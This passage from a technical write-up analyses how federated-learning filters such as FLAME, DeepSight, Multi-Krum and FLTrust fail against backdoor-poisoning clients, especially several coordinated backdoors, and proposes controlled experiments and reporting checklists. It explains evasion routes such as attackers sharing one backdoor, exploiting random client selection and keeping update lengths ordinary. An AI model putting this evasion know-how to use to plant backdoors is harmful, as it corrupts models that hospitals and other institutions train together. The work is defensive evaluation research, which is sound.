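### Honest clients that do not form a compact majority

FLAME assumes that most clients are honest and that their updates lie close together. CrowdGuard applies the same assumption to the models' behavior, treating the median model as honest and removing the smaller cluster. DeepSight allows honest clients to form several clusters, but its medians still require an honest majority. BackdoorIndicator doesn't require a majority, but it works only if honest training erases the server's test.

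With non-IID data, honest clients may be a majority without forming one tight cluster. Suppose 75 honest clients fall into three groups of 25, such as hospitals with three kinds of patients, and the groups are 0.5 apart. Another 25 clients are malicious, and each of their updates is 0.4 from the nearest honest group. FLAME needs a cluster of at least 51, so HDBSCAN has to join groups over links of length 0.5. By then it has already attached every malicious update to an honest group over links of length 0.4. FLAME will therefore accept at least some of the malicious updates, whether they carry one backdoor or five.

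Nguyen and colleagues saw the filter weaken in this way on CIFAR-10 when they varied the share of each client's images that came from one main class. At high shares, the filter no longer detected the malicious models. Clipping and noise still kept backdoor accuracy at 0%, and clean accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. But the test used a single backdoor and a model that had almost finished training, when losing honest updates does little harm.

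DeepSight has a similar weakness. When Rieger and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 client images of only one class, the filter caught none of the 20 malicious clients. If the typical honest client has a $T_k$ of 1, the limit for suspicion is 0.5, and no client can score that low. Clipping again prevented the backdoor from working. In a comparable test with six honest and four malicious clients, each holding a different class, CrowdGuard identified all ten correctly.

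Honest clients can also lose their majority by chance when the server picks only a few clients per round. If 25 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, about 7% of rounds will contain at least five malicious clients. With 40 malicious clients, the share rises to about 36%. FLAME's cluster needs six members in a round of ten, so with only five honest clients FLAME has to accept at least one malicious update. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of clients per round but always drew at least 60 from a population with 25 malicious clients, so the attackers could never be in the majority.

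## How to test a filter against several backdoors

Attackers usually get many tries, so a filter that catches 95% of malicious updates can still miss some. If the detections are independent, the filter catches all ten updates from one attacker with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 59.9%. If three attackers send ten updates each, it catches all thirty only 21.5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching all thirty, it would need to catch each one with probability 99.83%.

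The calculation depends on the number of updates, not the number of backdoors, so thirty updates that all carry the same backdoor also give 21.5%. To learn whether several backdoors are harder to filter than one, researchers need an experiment that separates the effect of the number of backdoors from the effect of the number of updates.

### Why detections are rarely independent

Clients that plant the same backdoor in the same way send similar updates, so a filter tends to catch or miss them together. With thirty such updates, a filter with a 95% detection rate would, in the extreme case, catch all thirty in 95% of training runs and none in the other 5%.

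Different backdoors can also change the result in the opposite direction. If the filter always catches two of the three attackers and catches each update from the third 85% of the time, the average is again 95%. But it catches all thirty updates only 19.7% of the time, and every update it misses carries the third attacker's backdoor. Some filters also remove a fixed number of updates per round. If Multi-Krum removes three and four malicious ones arrive, at least one gets in.

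A filter can also misjudge the same clients repeatedly. Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, tested filters for a network-intrusion detector that ten industrial sites train together, and found that Multi-Krum systematically excluded honest sites with unusual traffic. A malicious client whose data happen to look typical might be accepted just as consistently. The paper's threat model also lets attackers see which updates the servers accepted in earlier rounds, so they can learn from each rejection.

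### One accepted update may not be enough

One accepted update can plant a backdoor if the attacker uses model replacement, but an update of ordinary size usually has little effect by itself. Suppose a backdoor needs three accepted updates, and the filter again misses each update independently 5% of the time.

| Attack | At least one update accepted | At least three accepted for the same backdoor |
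|---|---|---|
| One attacker, ten updates | 40.1% | 1.2% |
| Three attackers, three backdoors, thirty updates | 78.5% | 3.4% |
| Three attackers, one shared backdoor, thirty updates | 78.5% | 18.8% |

Three attackers are far more likely to succeed if they share a backdoor, because all their accepted updates then count towards the same threshold. The threshold of three is only an illustration. Researchers could measure the real one by turning the filter off, letting in a fixed number of malicious updates and recording when the backdoor starts to work.

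Clipping raises this threshold. Dao and colleagues tested an attack in which all the malicious clients sent scaled-up updates in a single round. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99.4% without a defence and 0% with clipping. With Krum it was 75.8%, because the scaled updates resembled one another. But when the malicious clients took part repeatedly without scaling their updates, clipping only reduced the ASR from 58.2% to 48.9%, because many small updates in the same direction still add up.

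Filtering and clipping also affect each other. If the server clips every update to length $S$ and accepts $L$ updates, $a$ of them malicious, the malicious ones can move the model by at most

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}} \Delta_i \right\rVert \le \frac{aS}{L}$$

With three malicious updates among ten, the limit is $0.3S$. If the filter rejects three honest clients and accepts all the malicious ones, the limit rises to $0.43S$. Aljumaily and colleagues derive a similar bound and therefore report rejections of honest clients. The attackers reach the limit only when their updates all point the same way, which is easier with one backdoor than with three.

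A tight clipping limit also shortens updates from honest clients. In the calibration rounds of the PVBRF-ID study, the median honest update was 1.22 times as long as the optional limit, so clipping would have shortened more than half of the honest updates.

### An experiment that changes one thing at a time

Suppose researchers control twelve of the 100 clients in an experiment. In the first three arrangements below, four of the twelve plant backdoor A, and only the behaviour of the other eight differs between arrangements. In the last arrangement, all twelve clients plant all three backdoors. Every malicious client uses the same number of triggered examples.

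| Arrangement | First four clients | Other eight clients |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | A | Honest training |
| One shared backdoor | A | A |
| Separate backdoors | A | Four plant B, four plant C |
| Mixed backdoors | A, B and C | A, B and C |

Going from "A alone" to "one shared backdoor" adds attackers but no backdoors. Going from "one shared backdoor" to "separate backdoors" adds backdoors but keeps the number of attackers and the total number of triggered examples the same. However, this second change also leaves A with a third as many examples, which could weaken it even without interference. Comparing "separate backdoors" with "A alone" avoids this problem because A has the same four clients and the same examples in both. If A does worse in "separate backdoors" than in "A alone" when no filter is running, B and C are interfering with it.

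The researchers would then repeat every arrangement with the filter. Suppose that without the filter, A's ASR is 80% alone, 95% when all twelve malicious clients use A, and 60% alongside B and C. With the filter, the figures are 5%, 5% and 40%. That would be good evidence that the filter has trouble with several backdoors at once, because adding B and C raises A's ASR only when the filter is on. The number of malicious clients alone doesn't explain the failure, since the filter holds A's ASR to 5% when all twelve use A.

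"Mixed backdoors" keeps three backdoors and the same number of examples for each, but puts all three into every malicious update. It therefore tests the effect of how the adversary distributes the backdoors, which should matter for filters such as FoolsGold and Krum that respond in opposite ways to similar updates.

The same 12 clients could also plant two, four or six backdoors. To study the effect of the number of attackers, the researchers would keep three backdoors and use 3, 6, 12 and 24 malicious clients. Adding clients also adds updates, so one version of the test should keep the total number of malicious updates fixed. Giving backdoors A, B and C the same target class is another useful control, because backdoors interfere mainly when their targets differ.

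The trigger type should change only after that, for example from a fixed patch to a trigger that adapts to the model. Adaptive triggers can work even on a clean model, so researchers should measure their success rate before any poisoning. Each trigger should also be tested as the only backdoor, because otherwise a weak trigger's failure could be mistaken for interference from the other backdoors.

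All the arrangements should use the same starting model, client data and order of client selection, as the runs in *SoK* did. They should also get equal tuning. If the researchers choose the length of malicious training to suit one backdoor, three backdoors may fail only because they need more training.

### Getting the backdoors into the same round

If the server picks ten of the 100 clients at random, all three backdoors arrive together in only about 3% of rounds, and at least two do in 27%. A filter could therefore pass the test without often facing several backdoors at once, so the experiment needs a second setting in which every client takes part in every round.

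Both settings occur in practice. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cross-device learning, where the server picks a tiny fraction of thousands or even billions of devices each round, from cross-silo learning, where up to about 100 organisations, such as banks and hospitals, all take part in every round. Over 200 rounds of random selection, the twelve malicious clients would send about 240 updates, as many as in 20 rounds where every client takes part. But each update has a tenth of the weight when the server averages 100 updates instead of ten, so the arrangements can be compared only within the same setting.

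Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 prominent defence papers and found that about 30% used only MNIST, on which models are unusually hard to poison, and 40% used simplistic attacks. Tests should therefore be harder, with an attacker who knows the filter and a dataset with enough classes to give every backdoor its own target.

### What to record

The most important result is the ASR for each trigger and its own target. Researchers should report both the mean and the highest ASR, since the mean can be low even when one backdoor works. They should also test every trigger against every target. If trigger A starts to produce trigger B's target, the ASR for A's own target will fall even though the model still misclassifies the image.

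Acceptance rates also need to be broken down by backdoor. If three backdoors have the same number of updates, an overall rate of 10% could mean that the filter accepted 10% of the updates for each backdoor, or 30% for one and none for the others. For filters that only reduce an update's weight, the total weight given to each backdoor's updates is more informative than a count of accepted updates.

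Researchers should record how often the filter rejects each honest client, along with the model's accuracy on each class. A 5% rejection rate does little harm if the rejections are spread across all clients, but much more if the same five hospitals never contribute. Dao and colleagues measure false alarms in rounds without malicious clients, and clean accuracy in separate training runs with no attack. They also let each defence run for a while before the attack starts, because some defences change what honest updates look like.

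A defence can look effective or ineffective depending on when ASR is measured. In one of Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the robust learning rate defence held a fixed trigger to an average ASR of 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack. But the ASR had reached 100% at some point, and the backdoor lasted 97 rounds above 50% after the attack ended. It had apparently recovered once the attackers stopped.

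SoK calls a backdoor's success during the attack "exposure" and its success after the last accepted malicious update "persistence". With several backdoors, the last accepted update may come in a different round for each. If the filter last accepts an update carrying backdoor A in round 190 and one carrying backdoor B in round 60, B has had 130 more rounds to fade than A when the attack ends. Researchers should report both rounds, then continue training with honest clients only.

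Backdoors often either take hold or fail, so an average success rate of 50% may not match any actual run. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), another study of intrusion detection, criticises earlier tests for running each experiment only once, with a single random seed. Even 30 runs without a failure would leave some doubt, because a filter that fails in 10% of runs has about a 4% chance of passing all 30.

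### The reporting checklist

Lian and colleagues end *SoK* with a checklist for attacks that use several malicious clients. They wrote it mainly for split triggers, but most of the items apply directly to separate targets, and the rest need a different comparison.

| What the checklist asks for | What it means for separate targets |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers and how many took part in each round | The same, counted for each backdoor |
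| Malicious updates, triggered examples, weight in the average and trigger pixels | The same, as totals and for each backdoor |
| A run in which the same attackers use the complete trigger | A run in which the same attackers plant one backdoor |
| Position of the pieces and length of malicious training | Position and type of each trigger, its target and the length of training |
| ASR for single pieces and combinations of pieces | ASR for every trigger and target |
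| ASR after a period with only honest clients | The same, for each backdoor |
| Clean accuracy whenever ASR is reported | The same, preferably for each class |
| Malicious updates accepted by the defence | The same, for each backdoor |
| A check that no piece still works after the defence | A check that no backdoor still works after the defence |

Combining triggers tests something different when the backdoors have different targets. Four pieces of a split trigger share one target, so adding pieces should normally make the attack more likely to succeed. If an image carries triggers for "ship" and "bird", the model can choose only one, so no single prediction is correct for the attack as a whole. Such images can still show which backdoor dominates.

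Papers often omit basic facts about participation. Of the 15 papers that SoK checked for their use of the original split-trigger attack, eight do not report whether the malicious clients joined every round or had to wait for selection, and only one reports whether they scaled their updates. The SoK also finds that none of the defence signals it covers was designed for several coordinated targets.

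### Filtering updates that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation removes the information that most filters need. In one version, client $i$ splits its update into two shares, $\Delta_i = s_i^1 + s_i^2$, and sends each to a different server. The first share is random, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, so neither share reveals anything alone. Each server adds up the shares it holds, and the two totals give the sum of the updates:

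$$\sum_i s_i^1 + \sum_i s_i^2 = \sum_i \Delta_i$$

If the servers don't collude, neither learns any client's update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that secure aggregation makes backdoors easier to plant, because the server can't detect an unusual update or trace it to a client.

PVBRF-ID tries to recover some of this information without revealing the updates. As in FLTrust, a small clean dataset supplies a reference update $\Delta_0$. The two servers jointly check each hidden update against it:

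$$\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \le \kappa\,\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0) \ge \tau$$

The test reveals only whether each update passes. When an adaptive attacker controlled 30% of the sites and tried to ruin the model, this test plus clipping scored 0.641 on macro-F1, compared with 0.046 for plain averaging. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight.) Multi-Krum, which had access to the updates themselves, scored 0.052 higher than the test plus clipping.

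Backdoors passed the filter in Aljumaily and colleagues' system, which is plausible because a backdoored update can have an ordinary length and still point in roughly the same direction as the reference. The system also isn't ready to deploy, because they simulated some of the cryptography, including the secure comparison and the clipping.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two other approaches. PEAR computes similarities on encrypted updates, and FedGT borrows from group testing, in which one test covers several clients. Any test that examines only a group's total is worth trying with several backdoors, because opposing updates could partly cancel before the server examines them.

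Size limits are easier to combine with secure aggregation than distance filters. Aljumaily and colleagues list several earlier protocols that can check the length of a hidden update but not its direction. SoK warns that some coordinated attacks make each malicious update smaller while preserving their sum, so tests of filters that inspect individual updates should also include those attacks.

### Random selection and missing clean data

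Neither the attacker nor the server controls when a malicious client takes part. In the Reddit task that Dao and colleagues use, the server picks 100 of 83,293 clients per round, so each client is picked about once every 833 rounds on average. FoolsGold would usually have only one update from each client to work with. Its results with ten regular participants are therefore weak evidence of how it would work on phones.

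Some filters depend on clean data, which can be hard to obtain. A hospital network might agree on a small public dataset, but phone users' private messages have no obvious substitute. The clean data also need to cover the classes that attackers might target. SoK gave FLTrust 100 clean images on CIFAR-10, but in a task with 100 classes, that would average only one image per class.

A server without clean data could use the previous round's combined update as its reference, but the attackers helped shape that update. When Aljumaily and colleagues tried this, an adaptive attacker gained control of the reference and drove the macro-F1 score down to 0.012.

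*When Does Trust Help?* warns that tests often favor the filter by letting the server's clean data overlap with the clients' data or by giving the filter the attacker's trigger. Its own protocol keeps the server's data separate and treats the results of a filter that knows the trigger as an upper limit on performance. With several backdoors, a fair test should also hide from the filter the number of backdoors, their targets, and the number of malicious clients in each round. Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum that last number, so its strong results in their benchmark may be better than a real server could achieve.
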